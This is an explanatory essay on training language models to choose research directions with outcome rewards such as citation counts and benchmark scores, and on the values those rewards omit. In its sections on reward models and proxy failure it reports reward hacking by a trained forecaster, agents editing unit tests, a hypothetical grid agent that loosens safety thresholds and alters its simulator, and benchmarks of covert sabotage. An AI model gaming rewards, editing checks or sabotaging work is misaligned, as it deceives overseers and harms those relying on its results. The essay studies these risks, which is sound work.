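# Values that outcome rewards leave out when AI systems choose research

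## How is an AI trained to choose research by its results?

Scientists have to decide which questions are worth a year of work and which methods to try, and they usually need long experience to decide well. Developers now train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to make some of these decisions. The ability to make them well is called research taste, which *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the judgment of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. A research-choosing model is an AI system that ranks, selects or proposes research directions or methods.

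The main appeal is saving time and hardware. A language model can write hundreds of proposals, but the experiments still have to be run. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gathered records of 2,653 AI experiments that had used 171,862 hours on H100 processors (Nvidia chips for AI work), about 65 hours each. A model that could predict which experiments would give good results would save a good part of that time.

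Developers train an AI to choose research by having it predict which of two pieces of research did better. They already know both results and remove them from the descriptions the model reads. They check its answer against the known results, and the training procedure makes correct answers more likely. A training signal computed from the measured result of a research choice is called an outcome reward. The result might be a gain on a benchmark (a standard test with a numerical score) or a citation count (the number of later papers that refer to a paper).

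A citation count and a benchmark score are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people ultimately want from research. Under Goodhart's law, proxies tend to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises them. The two numbers also don't directly measure whether research makes AI systems safer, is hard to misuse, is understandable or does some good outside the laboratory, all of which people want. These omissions are easiest to see in the formulas themselves.

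### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, call their method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, or RLCF. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a rule scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RLCF, the feedback is citations from the scientific community.

They begin by defining impact. Let c_t(p) be the number of new citations that paper p collects in year t after publication, and E[c_t(p)] its expected value. The impact of the paper is the sum over all years:

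I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

The sum covers an unlimited number of years, so it may be infinite for a paper that people never stop citing. Tong and colleagues therefore compare papers in pairs. They subtract the second paper's running total from the first's, and the first paper has the higher impact if the difference settles on a positive number or grows without limit. A model has "scientific taste" if it can pick the paper with the larger I from a pair and the ideas it proposes also have a large I.

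An infinite sum of citations can't be observed, so the training data uses each paper's citations so far. From 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024, Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same narrow subfield and roughly the same date, so that a paper could not win merely by being older or belonging to a busier field. They kept a pair only if the better-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. For example, a paper with 40 citations could be paired with one that had 25, but not with one that had 30, because a lead of 10 is only 25% of 40. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics. Under this rule, a paper with fewer than eight citations can appear only as the less-cited paper in a pair.

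Scientific Judge is a model trained on these pairs. Its input is the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, with an instruction to determine which has the higher citation count. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with A or B. The reward is 1 if the letter matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question eight times. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75, so each right answer scores about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. The update then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, within limits that keep the model close to its starting point.

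Tong and colleagues tested the models before and after training. They presented every pair of papers twice, once in each order, and counted the pair as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. The table gives the accuracy in percent for two open models from Alibaba's Qwen series, with about 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts).

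| Test set | Pairs | Qwen3-4B, before → after | Qwen3-30B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers held out from training | 1,000 | 58.1 → 77.3 | 69.7 → 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7 → 80.9 | 71.7 → 83.1 |
| Papers from September–December 2025 only | 194 | 68.6 → 80.4 | 69.6 → 81.4 |
| Peer-review scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 65.3 → 79.4 | 76.8 → 88.5 |
| Online attention (Altmetric score) | 599 | 70.5 → 82.6 | 78.1 → 86.3 |
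| Biology preprints | 160 | 53.1 → 56.3 | 65.0 → 70.6 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much larger commercial model, scored 81.6% on the held-out papers without any such training, slightly below the trained 30-billion-parameter judge. Both Qwen models came out before the papers in the September–December row, so memory of those papers cannot explain the gain. Something in the titles and abstracts predicts citations, and the models learn to use it in training.

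The test measures something narrower than "long-term scientific impact", though. For the 2025 papers, Tong and colleagues took citation counts from July 2026, so the papers had between about seven and nineteen months to collect citations. The test pairs are also deliberately lopsided. In the held-out set, the winner leads by at least 32 citations and has at least twice as many as the loser. A funding committee choosing between two promising proposals faces a much closer call.

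### Turning the judge into a reward

A trained judge can score ideas that have no citations yet because nobody has written the paper. It can then serve as a reward model, which is trained to predict ratings or outcomes and whose output is used as the reward for training something else. A reward model does not have to be based on measured results. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on the ratings, from −2 to +2, that two individual PhD researchers gave to 2,000 research ideas, and built others from the scores of language models. In RLCF, the reward model is Scientific Judge, so the reward is based on citations.

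The model that it trains, Scientific Thinker, starts from the title and abstract of an existing paper and proposes a follow-up idea in the same format. Tong and colleagues used 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025 as starting points. For each one the generator writes eight ideas, and these play a round-robin tournament: every idea meets every other, 28 matches in all, and in each match the judge model outputs the idea that would have the higher citation count if both came out at the same time. The reward for an idea is its win rate,

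r = (matches won) ÷ (number of ideas − 1),

so an idea that wins five of its seven matches gets 5/7, or about 0.71. GRPO then does the rest as before.

After this training, the 30-billion-parameter generator beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and the 4-billion one did so in 76.5%. For starting papers from later in 2025, the figures were 83.0% and 76.0%. Some of this improvement has little to do with citations. When Tong and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3-4B as the reward model, the larger generator still won 73.0% of the time, so training the reward model on citations accounts for the other eight or nine points of its 81.5%.

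Three commercial language models judged these contests by voting on which idea was better. They received the same prompt as the reward model, which asked which paper has the higher citation count, so "higher potential impact" here means higher predicted citations. Together, the three models get 84.4% of real citation pairs right. But here they were voting on ideas from a generator that had been trained to score well with another language model on the same question, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested any of the ideas in an experiment.

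### Learning from leaderboards

Citations take months to arrive and depend on fashion. Benchmark scores come faster and look more objective. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas works better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than random guessing unless they had more help than a search tool. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, narrowed the question to one benchmark at a time and trained small models to answer it.

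Their data come from PapersWithCode, a website (now closed) that ranked published methods by score on public benchmarks. They collected 1,918 leaderboards in natural language processing, wrote a research goal for each usable benchmark, and had a language model extract a description of every competing method with the results and names removed. To decide which method won, they rescaled each metric on a leaderboard so that the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1, flipped those where lower is better, and averaged:

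s = (sum of the rescaled metrics) ÷ (number of metrics)

About 85% of the benchmarks report a single metric, so s is usually that metric on a new scale. In each pair, the method with the higher s is the right answer. The dataset has 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards, and 869 pairs were set aside for testing and checked by hand.

Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in two ways. The first trained it to predict the right answer directly, without reasoning. Strictly speaking, this used no reward, only a penalty for wrong predictions. Accuracy rose to 77.1%, from 20% untrained (25% when the untrained model reasoned first). As in Tong and colleagues' work, the model had to answer correctly with the options in both orders, so chance is again 25%. GPT-5 reached 61.1% with no special training. The second way was reinforcement learning, with the model writing out its reasoning before answering. A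 correct answer earned +3 points and a wrong one −3, with up to one point added or subtracted for formatting. This version reached 71.35%.

In an early run, the model's answers shrank to nine tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), just enough to earn the formatting points and give an answer, while the reward climbed back to its earlier level. Mule and colleagues then penalised responses under 600 characters, and the model began repeating three or four sentences before answering. It produced coherent reasoning only after they first trained it on a small set of worked explanations.

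It is less certain how well the skill transfers to other fields and test sets. On leaderboards outside language processing, from speech synthesis to molecular property prediction, the best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. On Wen and colleagues' test set, the trained model scored 67.5%, against 51.4% for GPT-4.1 with a search tool. The directly trained model was right more often when the newer method had won (84.9%) than when the older one had (69.7%), which suggests that it partly learned that recent methods tend to win.

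Mule and colleagues propose that such forecasters could serve as reward models for AI agents that do research, and could shortlist ideas before anyone tests them. They say they have not yet run the experiments that would show how well this works. RLCF has already used a reward model of this kind, based on citations.

### What the formulas leave out

In RLCF, the label depends only on citation counts. The judge earns reward for agreeing with that label, and the generator's reward depends on the judge's predictions about citations. The leaderboard forecaster's label depends only on benchmark metrics. Its reward also includes points for putting the answer on a properly marked line, but it has no term for whether the research could hurt someone.

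Four values are missing from both. Safety value is how much a piece of research lowers the risk of harm from AI systems. ResearchArena, by Libon and colleagues, is one of the 2026 papers that Zhong and colleagues gave to reviewers. It gives AI agents research tasks with a hidden side task of sabotaging the work they hand in, and tests whether an untrusted agent's output is safe to use. A good answer would be very valuable to anyone who relies on such agents, but it would not raise a method's rank on a question-answering leaderboard.

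Dual-use hazard is the harm that could follow if someone misused a result. A model that predicts how poisonous a molecule is helps chemists discard bad drug candidates early, but someone could also use it to search for poisons. A molecular-property leaderboard would score the model only on its accuracy, regardless of how people went on to use it.

Interpretability is how well people can understand a research result, or the inner workings of the system it produces. For example, of the two forecasters just described, one gives only a verdict and is right 77.1% of the time, while the other gives written reasons and is right 71.35% of the time. Those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Someone who has to defend a funding decision might well prefer the second forecaster, but a ranking by accuracy puts it lower.

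Societal benefit is the good a result does for people outside the research field. For example, a dictionary of positive and negative words in Amharic would make text-analysis tools more useful to speakers of a language that few AI researchers work on. Most of its users would not write papers, so it could do a lot of good and still receive few citations.

A value with no term of its own in the reward can still influence which research the AI chooses. Useful work often attracts citations, and a benchmark can be chosen because it measures something like safety. But this influence extends only as far as the value correlates with what is rewarded. If two ideas would collect the same citations and one would also give attackers a new tool, the RLCF label cannot distinguish them. The tests on review scores and online attention do not establish how strong the correlation is. Tong and colleagues note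 that the Altmetric score measures attention, not scientific quality or societal impact.

Other result-based signals have the same gap. Wang, Liu and colleagues have their model predict the change in a benchmark score relative to a reference system. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, score a proposal by its similarity to the closest match among papers published after a cut-off date, and they describe this as a surrogate for quality, not a complete measure of it. Adding more terms to the reward does not close the gap by itself. The reward in Gu and colleagues' system starts from a researcher's predicted rating and subtracts seven penalties, for unfaithfulness to the literature, lack of novelty, infeasibility, insignificance, incoherence, bad format and excess length. The significance penalty, for ideas of limited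 value even if they succeed, comes closest to covering societal benefit. No term covers safety value or hazard, so they can affect the reward only if the researcher took them into account when rating.

### Choosing a method and choosing a problem

How much these omissions matter depends on what the model is choosing. Some models pick a method for a problem that people have already set. The leaderboard forecaster is given the research goal and can only predict which of two methods will score higher on it. The system of Wang, Liu and colleagues picks three of sixteen candidate changes to a fixed AI training or inference setup. Adding records of earlier experiments in the same setup to its input, with no reward training, cut its average loss from missing the best candidate by 58%. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose and test ways of training a strong model under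 a weaker one's supervision, also work on a problem that people chose.

When a person chooses the problem, they have already made most of the decision about societal benefit and much of the decision about safety value. The reward can still leave out whether people can understand the AI's method and whether that method creates hazards that the benchmark does not record. When the AI also chooses the problem, all four values are at stake.

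The two kinds of choice also seem to draw on different abilities. Zhong and colleagues had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to 2025 and compared them with what human researchers published in 2026. In machine learning systems, the best-matching proposals from Meta's Llama 4 Scout shared a problem with 12% of the human papers and an approach with 1.3%. Human papers overlap with one another at 28% and 4%, so much of that difference arises because approaches are more specific than problems. Reviewers who did not know the source of each text still rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap on expected success (50 out of 100, against 71) and the smallest on presentation. Models propose recognisable problems more easily than methods that would work, which helps explain why developers want forecasters trained on results.

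RLCF has more influence on which problems are chosen. The generator's prompt allows it to move to other tasks or domains and to introduce entirely new problems, as long as the idea has "high academic value and potential impact". The judge that scores those ideas was trained only on comparisons between papers in the same subfield, so its training included no comparisons of, say, an optimisation algorithm with a study of drug safety. The generator also starts from highly cited papers, whose topics are already popular, and is rewarded for predicted popularity. A neglected safety problem will therefore score higher only if the judge predicts that people will cite it.

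## Why does a value left out of the reward lose out?

Safety can suffer in two ways under a reward that has no term for it, even though such a reward doesn't penalise safety. The first, drift, happens when a model picks research by its measured result and so also selects for whatever tends to accompany good results, such as a higher risk of misuse. The second, crowding out, happens when several values need the same money, time or computing power, and a model that raises the rewarded one takes resources from the others. Drift can raise or lower an unmeasured value, depending on how that value correlates with the score, while crowding out only lowers it.

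### Drift: picking the best of 100 proposals

Suppose a research-choosing model has the benchmark gain that each of 100 proposals would bring, and it picks the largest. If the gains follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the winner will on average lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That figure comes from a formula for the expected largest of n draws, which Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) published in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*:

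expected largest draw ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 100 it gives 2.50.

Now suppose that dual-use hazard also follows a normal distribution and has a correlation of 0.3 with the gain, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A proposal that is one standard deviation above the mean in gain is then, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in hazard. The winner's expected hazard is

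0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean.

About 77% of all proposals are less hazardous than that, and the winner has a roughly 18% chance of being among the most hazardous 5%. This happens even though nobody asked for a hazardous proposal and the reward has no term for hazard.

The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and the result depends on its sign. If safety value had a correlation of 0.3 with the gain, the same pick would be 0.75 standard deviations safer than average, still much less than the 2.5 from picking directly by safety value. If the correlation were zero, the winner would be no safer or more dangerous than a random proposal. A positive correlation is plausible for dual-use hazard, as the toxicity predictor example suggests.

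The drift grows slowly with the number of proposals. With 10,000 proposals, the winner is about 3.9 standard deviations above average in gain and 1.2 in hazard. With a million, the figures are about 4.9 and 1.5. Reinforcement learning applies the same selection gradually.

### Crowding out: four values and one budget

A model that chooses among finished proposals can't take anything away from safety, but one that writes the proposals or divides up a laboratory's budget can. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes this situation mathematically. A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Because resources are limited, past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The person gives an AI a reward that covers only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world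 until the reward is as high as possible.

Suppose a laboratory's research programme is scored on capability, safety, interpretability and societal benefit. No score can fall below zero, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The programme's total value is the sum of the scores. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same arithmetic for a system that recommends online content, with advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being as the attributes.) Because of the squares, each extra point on a score uses more of the 100 than the one before. Raising capability from 2 to 3 uses 5 units, and raising it from 9 to 10 uses 19.

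The programme starts with a score of 2 for capability and 4 for each of the rest, which uses 52 units. The reward counts only capability.

| Stage | Capability | Safety | Interpretability | Benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Spare resources used up | 7.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 19.2 |
| Other scores cut to 3 | 8.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 17.5 |
| Other scores cut to 2 | 9.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15.4 |
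| Other scores cut to 1 | 9.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.8 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

At first the reward works well, because spare resources go into capability, nothing else changes, and the total rises from 14 to 19.2. After that, capability can rise only at the expense of the other three. If they fall evenly, the total is back at 14 when each has dropped to about 1.4, and it ends at 10. The capability score, which is all the reward measures, rises throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tested rewards based on every possible pair of their four attributes, and each one eventually left the person worse off than at the start.

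They also prove two general results. The first is that if the process settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its floor. If safety were still above its floor in that state, the AI could lower safety slightly, use the freed resources to increase capability and earn a higher reward, so the state would not be final.

Ending at the floor isn't always a disaster. If safety, interpretability and benefit all had floors of 4, the laboratory would stop at 19.2. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For a given level of total value, u, it requires the states that the resources allow and that are worth at least u to form a compact set. This roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. If the set is compact and some unmeasured attribute has a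 low enough floor, fully optimising any reward that omits that attribute brings total value down to u or below. This holds for every u, however low.

In the proof, compactness guarantees that one of the states worth at least u has the highest reward. From that state the AI can lower the unmeasured attribute and raise a measured one, which gives a higher reward than any state worth at least u. An AI that pushes the reward towards its maximum must therefore end up in states worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set of states worth at least u is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete reward, and a way of maximising it, under which the total value keeps returning to u or above.

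When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. An attribute's sensitivity is the value of having slightly more of it, divided by the resources needed to get it. If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, then the condition holds, given some technical assumptions. In the laboratory, sensitivity is 1 ÷ (2 × score), so the lowest score is always most worth raising. Capability had the lowest score at the start, so rewarding it was right at first, but keeping that reward was a mistake.

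#### Changing the reward along the way

Both theorems assume that the reward never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating it. In their most effective scheme, the person rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes while the AI holds the others fixed, and then the person chooses a new pair.

At the laboratory's turning point, capability scores 7.2 and the other three values score 4 each. Capability and safety together use 68 units. The best split is 34 each, which brings both scores to 5.8 and the total to 19.7. Rewarding capability and interpretability next brings those two scores to 5 and the total to 19.8. Rewarding safety and benefit then brings all four scores to 5 and the total to 20, the highest possible.

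This depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The AI has to leave the other attributes alone, which is difficult if nobody can list them all. People have to know all four scores and act before the AI has moved too far, and both are harder with the weights of a reward in actual use than with four known numbers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an AI that may destroy any amount of an unmeasured attribute for a negligible gain in reward. With such an AI, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

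### When a weaker reward is better

Economists have studied this problem in human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the narrow skills tested, and said a fixed wage would be better.

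In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured performance. As long as the worker still does some of both tasks, the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the corresponding rates within each task. The denominator also accounts for risk through σ², the noise in the measurement, and r, how much the worker dislikes an uncertain income. If the measurement has no noise, the denominator is 1.

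Suppose that extra effort is worth 1 on either task. If the worker had only the measured task, the best pay rate for it would be 1. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, so that the tasks compete for the worker's effort, the best rate falls to 0.5. If extra effort on the unmeasured task is also worth 2 instead of 1, the best rate is zero, even though the employer can measure the measured task perfectly. If it is worth 3, the employer should penalise measured output.

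The sign of C₁₂ matters as much as its size. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. C₁₂ is negative for complements. At a ratio of −0.5, with both tasks worth 1, the best rate is 1.5, which is higher than it would be without the unmeasured task. For a model choosing research, checking for misuse and raising a benchmark score look like substitutes if both use the same limited number of experiments. Understanding why a method works and making it work better may be complements, in which case a strong reward for results would also encourage understanding.

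Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that fixed pay can be the best contract, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In their example, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless if the builder neglects all of these. The builder can shift attention freely between finishing on time and the unmeasured qualities, and will work a certain number of hours without a bonus, however those hours are spent. On a fixed fee, the owner can simply ask for a good mixture. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all of the builder's attention to it and makes the job worthless.

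The closest counterpart in AI is a model with no training on outcomes. It can propose research because it has learned from human writing, and people can direct it with instructions. The counterpart to the builder's bonus is a reward for benchmark gains. The argument for dropping that reward is therefore strongest where an omitted value is essential, as in research on dangerous pathogens, and weak where the value is desirable but not essential. Dropping the reward also has a drawback, since outcome training made Tong and colleagues' judges much more accurate.

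The comparison is loose because a language model earns no wage and doesn't tire, but the distortion requires neither wages nor fatigue. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI agents, on the grounds that the structure of their performance metrics is unusually transparent. Developers can inspect the reward formula and list in advance the values it omits, whereas an employer has to guess how staff will respond to a bonus scheme.

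Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider remedies other than weaker pay. One is to restrict what the worker may do, which they find most useful where performance is hard to measure. Another is to divide the work by how easily it can be measured, giving one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another the rest with weak ones. In research, developers could strongly reward a model for results when it chooses methods for a fixed problem, and leave the choice of problem to people. Holmstrom (1989), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, had similarly argued that it is especially costly for companies to mix innovation, which is hard to measure, with routine work, because people either neglect one of them or bear too much risk. Some tasks can't be separated, though. For example, whoever chooses a method also determines how well people will be able to understand it.

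### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The argument so far assumes that the score accurately measures something people want. Often the score is only a proxy, and it can diverge from its own goal as well as from the values it omits. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens.

*Regressional* failure happens when the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest score tends to favor lucky errors. If merit and luck vary equally across 100 benchmark results, on average half of the winner's lead over the mean is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls it the easiest kind of failure to deal with, since anyone who knows the typical size of the error can discount the score. But if that size is the same for every proposal, discounting the scores doesn't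 change which proposal ranks first. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable for any inexact measure.

The damage from noise depends on its distribution. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law, in which a few values dwarf all the others, with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal correlate negatively among the top scorers. Citations are a worrying case because a few papers collect thousands of them, sometimes for supplying a popular tool or dataset. The figure of 0.75 standard deviations for the best of 100 proposals also relies on normal distributions and would change with thicker tails.

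*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which people observed the relationship. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows, so its readings no longer have their usual link to the damage. A chemistry benchmark could fail in the same way. Up to undergraduate level, a higher score may mean a more helpful assistant and little extra hazard, but a score far above that level may come with the ability to plan the synthesis of a weapon. The laboratory programme has a similar break, since capability and total value rise together until the spare resources run out, and then move in opposite directions. *Embedded Agency* notes that such failures are harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

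In *causal* failure, raising or relying on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. Mule and colleagues' forecaster appears to prefer recent methods and may have learned a similar cue. If the forecaster served as a reward, a generator could score well by describing an ordinary method in recent terminology.

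A causal failure can happen even if nobody was mistaken about the relationship beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses an accurate wind model to place windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind. Similarly, if funders all followed the same citation forecaster, researchers would crowd into the topics it favours, and citations would become a worse measure of what scientists had found useful on their own.

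*Adversarial* failure involves someone else with different aims. In a story from colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras for the money. Researchers who know that a model ranks proposals by predicted citations could write their abstracts for the model or agree to cite one another. A company that drafts the shortlist could manipulate the result before the ranking, by making sure that the proposals likely to score highest all depend on its own product.

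The AI can also be the adversary. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover this, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point to recent reports of agents that altered unit tests (small automatic checks on code) to improve benchmark results. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes.

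### Where research may differ from the models

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a fixed resource limit, but research results can raise that limit. A better coding model speeds up safety experiments as well as other work, and an interpretability tool that exposes a bug may raise the benchmark score. If these gains are large, a reward for capability might raise all four scores in the laboratory example for a long time. Within a single year's budget or a fixed allocation of processors, the trade-off is much closer to the one in the model. The example also adds up the scores as though people agreed on how much safety is worth a point of capability, which they often don't.

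Laws, ethics committees and publishers' rules also keep some values from being lost entirely, but they protect a value only if they cover it and somebody enforces them.

Another assumption is that the AI fully maximises the reward, whereas real training stops earlier, and algorithms such as GRPO keep the model close to its starting point. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for a very capable agent, a safe fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and not how the agent produced them, would need to contain an enormous amount of information about what people want. The amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent would have to go through before finding one it could achieve. They also prove that, with weaker optimisation, an agent whose reward contains very little information can still do better than one that knows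 nothing about either the world or people's wishes.

This fits the laboratory's rise from 14 to 19.2, but it doesn't show when to stop. Finding the peak requires measuring the total, and a laboratory that could do that would not have needed to reward capability alone. The theorem about capable agents also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since a reward model does generalise from one paper to similar ones. But they still expected the information requirement to be prohibitive when they allowed perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes.

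The laboratory example is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats capability as valuable in itself. Citations and many benchmark gains are useful mainly for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example of a reward that confuses means with ends. An agent waits a long time for an opportunity, passes through an intermediate step where it loses 1 point, and reaches a goal worth M points, where M is large. Then it has to wait again. The best policy is to go through the step to the goal every time. But if the reward also gives the intermediate step M/20 points, and opportunities are rare enough, the agent gets more reward by staying at the step forever. Its true score is then −1 at every moment, the worst possible.

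They argue that this mistake arises naturally when a reward model learns from people's choices, because people choose many things for what they expect those things to lead to. Their example is not about research, but the same reasoning applies. If a benchmark gain is a step towards a system that helps patients, a model rewarded for benchmark gains can keep producing them without ever helping patients.

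## What do the rewards in use today leave out?

Outcome rewards take their standard of good research from a research community. A citation judge learns from the papers researchers chose to cite, and a leaderboard forecaster learns from the benchmarks they chose to compete on. The values researchers express in their papers are therefore some evidence of what these models learn.

### The values in highly cited papers

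*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examines the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The team of six read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every quality that its authors presented as desirable. They also graded how well each paper tied its project to a societal need and how much it discussed possible harm.

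| What the authors mention | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization to other data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any societal need | 32% |
| Any possible negative effect | 2% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Of the 32 papers that mention a societal need, 17 don't explain how the work would meet it, 11 explain it to some extent and 4 explain it rigorously. Only one paper discusses possible harm, and one more mentions it in passing. The other 98 don't mention deepfakes or surveillance, though they include work on face-swapping, video synthesis and identifying people in images.

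Slightly different figures from an earlier version also circulate. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), gave 87% for performance and 71% for papers that don't mention societal need (the published figure is 68%). The figure for harm is 98% in both.

Pairs of annotators independently graded 40% of the papers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.79 on possible harm, 0.60 on societal need, and 0.45 on which values a paper expressed. The finding on harm is therefore more reliable than the exact share of papers expressing any one value.

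The study records what authors wrote, which can differ from what their work does. A faster scheduling algorithm may help hospitals even if its authors never mention them. Birhane and colleagues also chose highly cited papers, as the ones that shape the field, and didn't compare them with rarely cited ones. So the study shows what successful papers have in common, but not that those features lead to more citations.

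Authors write more about harm when the format asks them to. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examined 88 papers on attacks against machine-learning systems. Nearly all had a broader impact statement, and 45 discussed negative effects on society. Researchers who study attacks already think about harm, so the share in other fields may be lower.

A larger study covers more of computer science in less detail. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, analysed 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They identified ten common values from a sample of 100 abstracts, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and built a word-list detector for each value. Two of the ten are societal implications and integrity, which covers fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. A third, understanding, means explaining a phenomenon or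 grounding it in theory, and is close to interpretability. None of the ten is specifically about dual-use hazard or the safety of AI systems.

Jiang and colleagues found that the emphasis depends on the subfield. Abstracts in AI areas such as computer vision highlight performance, generalizability and novelty. Abstracts on computational biology, the ethics of computing and human-computer interaction mention openness more often, and novelty and efficiency less. Jiang and colleagues compared relative emphasis and gave no percentage for each value, so their results can't confirm or correct the 96% and 68% in the smaller study.

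### What a citation-trained model would inherit

Nobody appears to have tested which of these habits a model trained on citations picks up, so we have to infer the answer from how the training works. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained can learn about a value only from pairs of abstracts that differ on it.

Suppose that less cited papers mention harm as rarely as the highly cited ones, and that the two papers in a pair are independent. Then neither paper mentions harm in 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, of pairs, and only about 4% of pairs differ on it. The judge would learn almost nothing about harm. It would be indifferent to it, which is different from learning to prefer harmful research. For societal need, the share of pairs that differ is 2 × 0.68 × 0.32, or about 44%. This is enough for the judge to learn something, but it could learn to favour mentions of societal need or to mark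 them down. Jiang and colleagues leave the link between values and citations to future work. (Abstracts are shorter than the passages that Birhane and colleagues read, so real pairs would probably differ less often than this.)

The effect is easier to predict for Scientific Thinker, their generator, whose reward depends on predicted citations. It would probably write abstracts that promise novelty and better performance, and seldom mention who might be harmed. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that valuing performance steers later research towards it. If researchers carried out the generator's proposals and cited the results, those citations would become training data for the next judge.

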